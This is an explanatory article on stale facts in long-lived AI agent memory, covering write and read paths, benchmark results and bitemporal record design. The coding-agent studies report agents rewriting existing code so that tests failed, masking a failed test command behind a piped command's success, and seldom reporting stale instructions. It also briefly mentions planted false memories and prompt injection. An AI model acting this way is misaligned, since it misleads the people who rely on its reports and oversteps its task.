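# Expiry and revalidation of stored facts in long-lived agent memory

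## What a stale memory is and how stored facts go out of date

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or code editor and using each result to choose the next step. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so an agent that serves the same person or project for months keeps notes outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and reads them back in later sessions. These notes are its memory store. A stored fact is a single record that asserts something about a user, a system or the world. It is stale if it was true when recorded but is no longer true.

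The store can be as simple as a text file. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing what agents remember, describes both instruction files, with names like AGENTS.md, and external stores. The agent's software loads the instruction files in full before work starts and searches the external stores for relevant fragments as the agent works. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons not to put the whole history in the prompt every time: long histories eventually exceed the length of any prompt, the computation needed to read them grows with the square of their length, and models lose track of facts in the middle of long texts.

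### One fact, from writing to action

Take an assistant that works for a self-employed web developer. It orders office supplies and looks after a small web service. Among its stored facts are these:

- The developer's home address is 14 Alder Street, Seattle.
- A printer cartridge costs $38 at the usual shop.
- The web service runs on port 8000. (A port is the number that directs network traffic to one program on a machine.)

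The agent stored the address in January, when the developer asked for a monitor "at my place" and typed out the street. The steps between such a remark and a finished record are called the write path. First, the agent's software passes the conversation to a language model, which extracts facts worth keeping. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a second step in mem0, a widely adopted open-source memory framework. The software fetches the five stored facts nearest to the new one, and a language model decides for each pair whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. The store held no other address in January, so the software added the record.

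It also computed an embedding of the text. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model produces from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers usually treat the lists as vectors and measure their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

In June the developer asks for a new cartridge, which starts the read path. The software computes an embedding of the request, finds the stored facts with the closest embeddings, and copies the top few into the model's prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of texts for relevant passages and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Early RAG systems searched fixed collections of documents, but in agent memory, as Omri and colleagues point out,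 the agent's own activity creates the collection and keeps rewriting it.

The model reads the address, fills in the order form and pays. The address is a premise of that action, a fact that must be true for the action to be correct. If the developer moved to Portland in April, the cartridge goes to whoever lives on Alder Street now. No component has malfunctioned, since the extraction was accurate and the search found the most relevant record. Only upkeep of the store between sessions could have caught the problem, and Omri and colleagues call this stage "weak or absent" in many current systems, where records pile up.

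### Why similarity search cannot tell old from current

Suppose the agent did learn of the move and added a second record with the Portland address. Both records are about where the developer lives, so both of their embeddings are close to that of any request that depends on this information. Nothing in either embedding makes the search rank the newer record higher.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search of stored real-world facts returns an outdated version. The test used facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for or who chairs an organisation. Each version was stored as a sentence, and a query then asked for the current value of each of 468 facts. Plain embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them and the current version first for 46%. It returned the wrong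 fact altogether less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the errors came from choosing an outdated version of the right fact. Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of current answers to 92.5%, but this method works only if the dates are reliable and the newer version is in the store.

A system cannot reliably catch the conflict earlier, when it writes to memory, by treating any new sentence that closely resembles an old one as its replacement. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) uses the port number to explain why. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, while a rewording that keeps the first sentence's meaning may change half its words. Yadav, who develops a memory product for agents, compared 98 labelled pairs of statements. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original and restatements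 0.800, a difference that means little with only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements. More importantly, both kinds ranged from about 0.5 to 1, so no similarity cut-off could have separated them, at least with the embedding model Yadav used.

### Stale, false from the start, or out of date in the weights

Some records are wrong from the start. The extraction step may have written "port 8008" by mistake or turned a coincidence into a rule. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) traces false memories in agents to three causes: spurious correlation, a shift in the environment, and conflict between pieces of knowledge. Of these, only a shift in the environment makes a true record stale. An attacker can also plant a false record. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) contrasts such corrupted notes with a stale one, which is "faithful to past observations".

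The difference affects what the agent should do with the record. The note of port 8008 was wrong from the day it was stored, so its age doesn't help reveal the error, and once someone finds the mistake there is little reason to keep it. The Seattle address was once correct, and deleting it would lose useful history. It shows where January's monitor went, and a question about last year's tax return may still call for it. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to trace the memories that new evidence undermines, likewise notes that stale memories may no longer support current decisions but remain valid as historical records.

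Models also carry facts in their weights, and these too go out of date once training ends. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this internal memory, as opposed to external memory, which an agent can read and rewrite. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested how eight leading models handle outdated facts when they can search the web. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026, after the models' training data ended. When asked directly about recent deaths like his, the models at high reasoning effort were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly every configuration. With each model's own search tool, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points when requests didn't name the person, such as a request for veteran British computer scientists who might write a foreword. In most of the failures that the team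 examined, the model never searched to check whether its assumption still held.

An agent with a memory store can fail in the same way, by relying on something it could have checked. But each stored fact is a separate record, so the software can attach a date, a source and a limit on its use, which it can't do for a fact in the model's weights.

### Announced and silent change

How an agent can recover from a stale record depends on whether any evidence of the change has reached it.

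A change is announced if the agent has received some evidence of it, direct or indirect. "I've moved to Portland" is direct evidence. In a subtler example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models notice outdated memories, a user whom the assistant knows to live in Seattle mentions a new lease and the utilities for an apartment in Portland. The user never retracts the old address. *STALE* calls this an implicit conflict, but it still counts as an announced change because the agent has enough information to infer that the user has moved.

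After an announced change, the agent already has the evidence it needs, but it can fail to use it at several points. The extraction step may miss the remark about the lease. The software may store the new address without linking it to the old one, and the search may then rank the old one higher. Even with both versions in the prompt, the model may pick the wrong one, as Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a study of when models rely on stale notes, gives the example of an agent that books a remembered "usual airline" although the current, authoritative context already contains the right one. Better software could in principle fix all of these faults without checking the outside world.

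A silent change is a change in the world that the agent has received no evidence of. Ren and Zhang describe an assistant that reimburses a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account for next time. Later the number passes to someone else, and no message or log entry reaches the agent. When the user asks for another payment, the assistant recalls its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. A memory system that revises old records only when new information arrives can't prevent this error. A search for contradictions within the store would also find none.

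Ren and Zhang tested this in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. The agent, running on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B, attempted each task six times, and in some runs the researchers altered the underlying database without notice after the third attempt. Across 700 tasks, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory succeeded in 83.4% of its last three attempts if the database stayed the same, and in 18.4% if it changed. An agent with no memory succeeded in 68.9% after the change. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) warns that stale recall "can be worse than no recall at all", and in this experiment it was much worse. The test was harsh, though, because in every altered run the researchers changed the very record on which the right answer depended. The figures therefore measure how much damage a relevant silent change does, but not how often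 such changes happen in ordinary use.

An agent needs information from outside the store's contents to deal with a silent change. One example is the fact's age, since a price recorded nine months ago has had nine months to change. Age is only grounds for suspicion, because some old facts are still correct and some facts go stale within an hour. A notice from the source is more useful than age. For example, a shop could send a message whenever a price changes, though this works only if the shop offers such a service and the message arrives. Without a notice, the agent can revalidate the fact, which means checking it against its source or the world before relying on it.

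An agent sometimes checks a stored fact in the course of its ordinary work. *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on rationing rechecks, distinguishes these incidental observations from checks that the agent must make specially, instead of doing other work. An agent that connects to the web service every day will soon notice a new port. But a backup server that it contacts twice a year could have moved long ago, and the agent would find out in the middle of the task that needed it.

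### How the three facts change, and who can confirm them

Whether a change is announced or silent depends on the agent's evidence, so the same event can be either. The developer's move is silent until the remark about the lease and announced from then on. People move rarely and tend to talk about it when they do, so a conversational assistant has a fair chance of hearing about it. Address-validation software can confirm that 14 Alder Street exists and takes parcels, but not who lives there. The developer could settle that by answering one short question, but an assistant that asks before every order will soon annoy them.

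The cartridge's price is different. The shop can change it at any hour and has no reason to tell the agent, so the agent hears about almost none of the changes. But the agent can confirm the current price on the shop's own page in a second, without bothering anyone. How long the stored fact stays true also depends on how the agent words it. *ERRAND* lists "a price band holds" among the facts that an agent can check, and a band can stay true after an exact price goes stale. A change from $38 to $39 makes "costs $38" stale but leaves "costs under $40" true. If the developer's only instruction is to buy below $40, the agent needs only the band to place the order.

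Port numbers change when somebody reconfigures or migrates the service, perhaps once in several years. A configuration file or a colleague's message usually mentions the change, but the agent may not have read it. The agent can check the number against either the file or the running service. A stale port number is usually easy to notice because the connection fails. However, a migration sometimes leaves the old copy of the service running on port 8000 while the current one runs on 8080. An agent that still uses port 8000 then connects and gets a normal response, but it has updated the wrong copy. A successful connection shows that something is listening on the port, but not that it is the right service.

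### What a designer has to decide

The first decision is what to record. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an engineering post from October 2026, describes an assistant that has stored a manager's preferred format for summaries and a remark that a project called Atlas is due on December 15. The date in the official project system later changes to November 18, but the assistant still gives December 15 in a correctly formatted summary. Microsoft advises remembering the preference but looking up the date in the system of record, the database that the organisation treats as authoritative. By the same reasoning, the assistant in the running example might store the address of the shop's product page instead of the price. Later decisions rely on knowing where a fact came from and when, so if the assistant does store a fact, it should also keep the source and date, and preferably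 both the period in which the fact was true (its valid time) and the period in which the store held it (its recorded time).

When the agent learns of the move to Portland, it should supersede the Seattle address, which means replacing it with the new one while keeping the old one as history. To do so, it has to recognise that a remark about a lease concerns the home address, and perhaps also that a stored note about the nearest parcel locker is now out of date.

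An agent retires a stored fact when it gets evidence that the fact is out of date, but a fact can change without the agent getting any such evidence. The designer can therefore give a stored fact an expiry time, after which the agent must recheck the fact before using it. A price might expire after a day and an address after a year. Both numbers are guesses about how quickly that kind of fact changes, and a single expiry time for the whole store would be a bad guess for most of the facts in it.

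When to recheck a stored fact depends on what the agent is about to do, which an expiry time doesn't take into account. A slightly old price hardly matters if the developer has asked roughly what cartridges cost, but it matters more if the agent is about to order two hundred. The decision depends on the chance that the fact has changed, the harm if it has, and the resources needed to check.

If a recheck fails or the person who knows does not reply, the last decision is whether to abstain, which means declining an action because the agent cannot make its premises safe enough. *SafeCommit* (2026), a paper on when agents may safely act on memories, gives the example of an agent asked to delete temporary files and email a colleague that the job is done. Its memory lists a folder as disposable and a recipient as approved, but the folder may now hold shared results and the recipient may have changed.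 The agent can inspect the folder and verify the recipient. If doubt remains, it can move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, or ask a person. An agent can also decline only part of a task. If the developer's address is in doubt and no one has answered the assistant's question, the assistant can still put the cartridge in the basket and leave the order unpaid.

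## What happens when agents act on outdated memory

The payment assistant in Ren and Zhang's experiment had no sign that its note was stale. In easier tests, where the agent has the correct information in its prompt or can get it with one command, agents often still use the stale version.

### An old fact beside the new one

Poikarayil and colleagues used a question set in which the memory is a numbered list of 455 statements, and each statement replaces any earlier one it contradicts. The later versions are often false in the real world. For example, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is Pierre Beaumarchais in an early statement and Thomas Kyd in a later one, so the right answer is Kyd. Of the 100 questions, 74 concern a fact with an older version in the list, and the other 26 concern a fact with only one version.

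The team first varied how much text the search returned. The search ranked statements with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query. With a limit of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), it returned about four statements, and the model Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly. With a limit of 512 tokens, it returned about 34 statements, and accuracy fell to 32%.

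Retrieving more text lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 12.2% on the 74 questions with two versions of a fact. More text usually helps because it is more likely to contain the answer, but here the search already returned the newest statement for all 100 questions at 64 tokens. For the 74 questions, it returned both the stale and newest versions at every limit. The extra text added about 30 statements on other subjects, which made it harder to choose between the two versions. Accuracy also fell from 100% to 88.5% on the questions with a single version, so part of the loss was ordinary distraction. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model to cause either effect.

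A second experiment separated the effect of the conflict from that of length. For each of the 74 questions, the team wrote two prompts of four statements. One contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the stale version replaced one of the unrelated statements, so the two prompts were almost equal in length. The instructions in both were to treat higher numbers as newer and to ignore ordinary knowledge. With the first prompt, both Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. With the second, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8%). In all 50 errors, the model gave the stale answer.

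The main weakness of this test is that the stale answer was usually true in the real world. For example, one pair of statements changes the capital of France from Paris to Harare. A model that answers "Paris" may be relying on what it learned in training, and the old statement may only have made that answer slightly more likely. The test can't separate these two influences. Both models are also small by late-2026 standards.

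Murshed compared two stores using real changes rather than invented facts. Both stores returned the same statement first for each of 468 questions. One store had overwritten the outdated versions, while the other had kept them, so they usually appeared among the next four results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the store that overwrote outdated versions and 32.7% with the store that kept them. GLM-4.6, a larger model, answered 97.9% and 68.4% correctly, respectively.

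These prompts showed no dates. When Murshed added the year to each statement, the gap disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. Without the years, the models could rely on little except the order of the statements, so most of the loss came from the prompt. Sorting the top two results by date had greatly improved the search itself, but it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 22.9 points compared with unsorted results. Reversing the sorted results raised its accuracy to 13.9 points above the unsorted results.

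Dates on stored facts help only if they are right. *The Memory Trust Gap* tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 150 small tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt always contained the current, authoritative value, and the researchers added a stale note. The three larger models ignored a plain stale note, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. The researchers then made the note look more current, for example by giving it a later date than the authoritative entry. When the note looked most current, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. In a separate test, a one-day difference in the dates sharply increased how often models followed the note. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more.

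Ordinary software could create this problem by accident. Suppose a nightly job rewrites "lives at 14 Alder Street, Seattle" in the developer's notes in a standard format and stamps it with that day's date. The stale address then looks newer than the remark about Portland.

### A stale map and a filter

The most reliable remedy in *The Memory Trust Gap* was to remove the stale item from the prompt. Accuracy was between 37% and 49% when the prompt contained both the stale and current versions, unmarked, and at least 95% for all four models when the stale one was removed. However, the researchers already knew which item was stale, which an agent would have to work out for itself.

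Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested whether a model can do this by comparing its notes with what it currently observes. They used FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses an eight-by-eight grid from one corner to the opposite one. Most squares are ice, but some are holes, and stepping into a hole ends the game, which the researchers count as a death. The agent's memory held one note for each square, such as "square (2,5) is frozen ice and safe to walk on." The researchers then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. In the main setting, these changes came in clusters and made about 14% of the notes stale.

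At every step the prompt also included the whole current grid as text, which was always accurate, so the agent didn't need the partly outdated list. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played 50 maps five times each. It died in 74.4% of the games with the list and in 28.0% without it. Across the study, its fatal games with the list lasted 8.5 steps on average, while its successful crossings took 14.5. Sun and Zhang think the fatal games were shorter because the agent walked directly into holes that the list described as ice.

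Their filter runs before the first move. The software splits the 64 notes into batches of ten and sends each batch to the model with the current grid. The model labels each note stale or valid, and the software leaves the stale ones out of the agent's navigation prompt. If the grid changes during play, the software repeats the check. With this filter, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 14.4% to 32.8%. It died in 31.6% of games and ran out of time in the rest. Small batches were important, because when the model checked all 64 notes in one query, it still died in 66.0% of games.

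The other three models that Sun and Zhang tested on this task suffered less. These are the death rates in the main setting:

| Model | Unfiltered notes | No notes | Filtered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

The last two rows need some caution. Qwen3.6-Plus's rates are all multiples of 2%, as if each of the 50 maps had produced only one distinct result, so the difference between 12% and 8% may reflect only two maps. In each of the experiment's three settings, GLM-5.1 had the same success rate, to three decimal places, with no notes, with the filter and with the single-query check. Sun and Zhang don't explain why.

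In every row, the agent died least often with no notes, which is unsurprising because the current grid already contained everything useful. The experiment shows that a filter can remove much of the harm from stale notes, but it couldn't show a benefit from the good notes the filter keeps.

Sun and Zhang also replaced GPT-4o's judgments with perfect labels, so that the filter removed exactly the stale notes. GPT-4o's success rate changed by at most two points, which was not a significant difference. One reason is that its own judgments were already accurate, with an F1 score above 0.91 when all changes came before the game. F1 combines the share of flagged notes that are stale with the share of stale notes that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The other reason is that GPT-4o plays this game badly in ways that better labels can't fix. Even with no notes and a correct map, it died in more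 than a quarter of its games.

Sun and Zhang also argue that the agent stepped into holes even after the filter had removed the misleading note. Their evidence is that, in the main setting with the filter on, every death on a changed square occurred in a game where F1 was above 0.9. But the filter can miss a note or two and still score above 0.9, and one missed note can be fatal, so the comparison with perfect labels is better evidence.

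The filter depends on how well the model perceives the current state of the grid. When the researchers showed the grid as a coloured picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still judged the notes well, with an F1 of 0.887, so the picture was legible. Compared with text, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.13 and GPT-4o's by 0.60. GLM-5.1's score dropped to 0.067. It flagged 5.0% of "safe" notes when the square was still ice and 4.5% when the square had become a hole, so the picture had almost no influence on its judgments. It reported full confidence in every judgment, so a rule that ignored low-confidence answers would have caught none of the errors. In a small trial using pictures, with three games on each of ten maps, filtering gave no consistent improvement.

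This kind of filter also needs an observation relevant to the stored fact. If the assistant has the web service's configuration file open, it can notice that port 8000 is out of date. But nothing on the cartridge's order page would show that the developer has moved.

### Outdated instruction files in coding agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested current models on the instruction files of coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 software projects.

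Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from open-source projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, a file's old location, and a step in a procedure for adding a component. They had Claude Code fix 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs.

Agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs with the stale test command, since every fix ended with running the tests. They used it in 55 of 80 runs with the stale procedure. They did so almost every time the bug report was vague, and less often when it named the faulty function. They never used the stale file location in 84 runs, because no bug required that file. When the stored line was correct, no agent touched the old path.

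The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so an evaluation that measured only whether the bug was fixed would have found no harm. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix tested nothing. The stale command found no tests to run and exited with an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the shell reported that second command's success.

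The stale command caused little extra work. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with it and 5.8 with the corrected command. The team treats even this difference as exploratory, because it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. Deleting the stale command from the procedure didn't fully solve the problem. Sonnet still made 7.8 calls, since it had to work out how to run the tests, and in 20 of 80 runs the agent guessed the old folder from the layout of the code.

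None of the 732 runs ended with a corrected instruction file. In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent followed a stale line, it then found the right place, usually within a few calls. It mentioned the problem in its final report in only 21 of those runs and never suggested correcting the line. The task was to fix a bug, so this shows what agents do by default. They might well correct the file if asked, but otherwise the next session starts with the same stale line.

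An agent may notice that something is wrong when a folder is missing, but some outdated instructions produce no error. Xu and Wu (2026) tested such instructions in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and the existing code uses another. For example, the file may specify the `print` function for status messages while all the code uses a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, twice.

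The agents made 720 choices between conventions. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of them, the existing code in 4.2%, and neither in the rest. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI pointed it out in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

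Xu and Wu's explanation is that the agent's software presents the instruction file to the model as an instruction but presents code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file. A model can therefore detect that an instruction no longer fits the code and still follow it.

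The remedy was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. This single sentence was in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. With the sentence in place, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and all 160 runs passed their tests. This result fits the explanation, although the sentence might also work simply because it addresses the conflict directly.

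The instruction file was the outdated source in every project, so the sentence always favoured the right one. A team that has just decided to replace `print` with logging may update the file first and the code over the following months. During that time, the same sentence would keep agents writing `print`. Xu and Wu didn't test this case. Because their sentence always favours the code, it suits only teams whose code is usually more current than their documentation.

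### When a stale memory is worse than none

An agent with outdated memory can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated agent that chose tools for 160 tasks. The tool that worked in the early tasks stopped working for a stretch of 40 later ones. Over 50 runs with different random tasks, an agent that added records but never retired any succeeded in 21.0% of the tasks in that stretch, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The results were similar when the tools processed real data files (20.3% and 29.8%). The gap was far larger in a third test, where a user's preferences reversed and fresh feedback from the user determined the right answer. There, the agent succeeded 13.8% of the time with the old records and 83.7% with no memory. The team's method, which retires a record after repeated contradictions, reached 95.0% in both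 tool tests.

A fixed program, rather than a language model, made the choices in these three tests so that the results would depend only on what was in memory. The 21.0% figure therefore shows what happens to an agent that follows stale records, but it does not measure how often a real model would follow them.

The paper also gives a simple condition for when memory does net harm. Let *s* be the chance that the search returns a stale value, *f* the chance that the agent follows it once it is in the prompt, and *b* the gain in success, compared with having no memory, from stored facts that are still current. Memory is worse than none if

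*s* × *f* > *b*

The left side is the rate of errors that stale values add. The condition assumes the store also holds the current value, so the agent would have answered correctly without the stale one.

The FrozenLake results are easy to understand in these terms. All the notes were in the prompt, so the agent always saw the stale ones. The prompt also contained the current grid, so *b* was close to zero. With *b* that low, any tendency to follow the notes made memory harmful, and this tendency was much stronger in GPT-4o than in Qwen3.6-Plus.

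After a silent change, the store doesn't hold the current value, so the calculation is slightly different. Ren and Zhang's success rates were 83.4% with a correct record, 18.4% with a stale one, and 68.9% with no memory, measured after a change. If an agent without memory does equally well whether or not records change, memory adds 14.5 points when the record is correct and loses 50.5 points when it is stale. These effects balance when 14.5 / (14.5 + 50.5), or about 22%, of tasks depend on a stale record. Below that share, the agent is better off with memory even if it never checks anything. The chance of being stale is probably far below 22% for the developer's home address, but could be well above it for a nine-month-old cartridge price. However, the calculation counts every failure equally, and a payment to a stranger is worse than a failed lookup.

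The comparison also depends on what the agent does when it has no memory. In Ren and Zhang's test, it could look the information up again. *The Memory Trust Gap* included 150 tasks where the agent could only guess without the stored fact, such as booking the user's usual airline. Without a note, the models picked one of three options roughly at random and were right about 36% of the time. When given a stale note, they followed it in at least 92% of cases, so their accuracy fell almost to zero. Stale memory was worse than none on this measure, but a real assistant without a note would ideally ask the user instead of guessing.

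The effect of outdated memory also depends on whether the agent can notice the mistake. Sonnet used no more tool calls with the stale test command than with no command at all, because it eventually noticed that no tests had run and found the right folder. When an outdated convention still works, the agent sees no such failure. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which coding agents chose the better of two implementations in every decision when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% of decisions with no standard, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse practice. The payment to a stranger is similarly hard to notice, since the transfer goes through normally and the agent has no reason to check it.

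Results from more realistic agents are less uniform. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a pilot study of tool-using agents, added stale records to several memory systems, and only one performed worse by a statistically significant margin. The agents also often failed to use good records. The retrieved text contained the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

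### Whether newer models do better

Much of the evidence for harm comes from small or old models. The equal-size swap used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the tests with misleading dates used models with at most 8 billion, and the largest effect in FrozenLake came from GPT-4o. No one appears to have rerun these experiments on the strongest models of late 2026.

In these studies, newer models mostly handled outdated memory better. Qwen3-14B resisted the stale statement far better than Qwen2.5-7B did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus died less often than GPT-4o with the same stale notes. But the two studies of instruction files show that the problem persists in newer models in at least one form. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are far more capable than any model in the equal-size swap, yet they followed the outdated file in nine choices out of ten. Claude Code's model had usually spotted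 the conflict, so better detection alone would not have helped.

Stronger models may also gain less from a memory system. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared the Mem0 memory framework with putting a whole 19-session conversation into the prompt. Mem0 scored 78% and the whole conversation 74% with the older GPT-4o-mini, 80% and 92% with GPT-6 Luna, and 95% each with Claude Opus 5.5. These overall scores don't separate out questions about facts that changed, but if the benefit of a memory system is this small, even a low rate of errors from stale records could outweigh it. Replacing the system with the full history wouldn't necessarily remove those errors, because the history contains the outdated statements too. When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B all 455 statements in order, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, and only 15% of those where the list also contained an older version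 of the fact.

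## Recording when a fact held and retiring it when it is replaced

Many of the stale answers in these experiments came from a model choosing between two versions of a fact with no reliable way to tell which was current. Software can prevent much of this by dating stored facts and keeping replaced ones out of the prompt, but both require more than one date per fact.

### Two times for every fact

Suppose the developer's move happened on a slightly different timeline. The assistant records the Seattle address on 10 January. The developer moves to Portland on 1 February but doesn't mention it until 3 March. After that message, the store could hold these two records:

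| Field | Seattle record | Portland record |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 14 Alder Street, Seattle | 22 Birch Road, Portland |
| Valid-from | unknown, but by 10 January | 1 February |
| Valid-to | 1 February | (open) |
| Recorded-at | 10 January | 3 March |
| Last-confirmed | 10 January | 3 March |
| Source | user's message, 10 January | user's message, 3 March |
| Superseded-by | Portland record | (none) |

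The valid-from and valid-to dates give the fact's valid time, and recorded-at marks the start of its recorded time. Until 3 March, the Seattle record had no valid-to date and no superseded-by link.

On 15 February, the store holds only the Seattle record, so if someone asks where the developer lived on 10 February, the agent answers Seattle. That is wrong, but the agent has not yet received any evidence of the move. By 5 March, the store shows that the Seattle address ended on 1 February, so the agent answers the same question with Portland.

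The developer may also ask on 5 March why a parcel ordered on 15 February went to Alder Street. A program can reconstruct what the store held on 15 February by ignoring every later record and any valid-to date added because of one. The Seattle address then has no end date, so the agent was using the best information it had.

A store with a single date per fact gets one of these answers wrong. If it keeps only the recording date, the developer seems to have moved to Portland on 3 March, and a tax form that asks when they became resident in Oregon will be wrong by a month. If it keeps only the date of the move, the residency date is right, but the agent appears to have had the move on record on 15 February and failed to use it.

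Database researchers have separated these two kinds of time since the 1980s, and Yadav notes that the 2011 standard for the database language SQL supports both. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a formal treatment of contradictions in agent memory, writes a query on both times as

asof(*M*, *t*ᵥ, *t*ₛ)

where *M* is the memory store, *t*ᵥ is the date in the world and *t*ₛ is the date in the store's own history. In the example, asof(*M*, 10 February, 15 February) gives Seattle and asof(*M*, 10 February, 5 March) gives Portland.

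Wang also defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation, different values, and overlapping valid times. Each period includes its start but not its end, so "Seattle until 1 February" and "Portland from 1 February" are compatible. Before the Seattle record had an end date, it contradicted the Portland record.

The simplified seven-line record above relies on the superseded-by link to show when the software filled in the valid-to date, which works for one replacement. If the developer later says the move was on 8 February, overwriting the old date would erase what the store held before the correction. Wang's design gives each row a start and an end for both its valid time and its recorded time, so a correction can close one row and open another.

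The last-confirmed date changes only when a source affirms the fact again. If the developer says in September that Birch Road is still right, the software updates that date and nothing else. A job that only reformats notes must not change any dates. The software also has to allow for missing dates. If the developer had said only "I've moved to Portland", the valid-from date should be "unknown, but by 3 March". Writing "3 March" would repeat the error that the second date was meant to prevent.

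There is some evidence that the separation helps models answer questions. Wang cites TSM, a memory system that gained 12.2 points of accuracy on two tests of long conversations by distinguishing when people talked about an event from when it happened.

### Why the newest record should not always win

The simplest way to use dates is to prefer recent records. In recency-weighted retrieval, the search score combines a record's similarity to the query with a bonus for being new. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) cites work by Grofsky in which a light preference for recent text improved retrieval of fresh facts but had limits on broader questions about change over time.

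*FadeMem* (2026), a design for gradual forgetting, applies the preference only after a language model has judged that a new memory contradicts an old one. The software then multiplies the old memory's strength by

exp(−*ρ* × min(*d* / *W*, 1))

where *d* is the number of days between the two memories, *W* is a fixed window in days, and *ρ* sets how strong the effect is. With *ρ* = 1, an old memory keeps 61% of its strength if the gap is half the window, and 37% if the gap is the whole window or longer.

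This formula handles quick corrections badly. If the developer types "port 8008" and writes "sorry, 8000" a minute later, *d* is almost zero and the multiplier is almost 1. The wrong record therefore hardly weakens, even though such a quick correction is a very clear sign of error.

Preferring new records has a more general flaw, because a record's age does not determine whether it is true. The developer's date of birth may be the oldest fact in the store and will never go stale, but a recency bonus ranks it below last week's small talk. A new record can also be wrong. If the assistant reads a 2024 email that gives the Alder Street address and the extraction step saves it as a fact, it becomes the newest record of where the developer lives. Comparing valid times would catch this error because the email is dated, but comparing dates would not reveal a mistake in a message from this morning.

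Database engineers call the rule of keeping the newest version "last write wins". *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) objects that this rule follows the larger timestamp "regardless of evidence", so several copies of a store can agree with each other and all be wrong. The system in that paper instead scores the evidence for each claim and abstains when two claims score almost the same. It also stores each agent's stated confidence but doesn't use it to choose between claims. *MemTxn* (2026), a system for updating agent memory safely, keeps the newest version only where the application has declared that the newest version counts as true.

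An agent also needs to know why two records disagree. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three cases and warns against handling them all with a newest-wins rule:

- The world changed, as when the developer moved. The old record gets a valid-to date and stays as history.
- The old record was wrong from the start, as with port 8008. Giving it a valid-to date would create a false piece of history.
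- Both records are true in different contexts. The developer may want office supplies sent to Birch Road and client hardware sent to a shared workshop. Neither record should retire the other, and each needs a note of when it applies.

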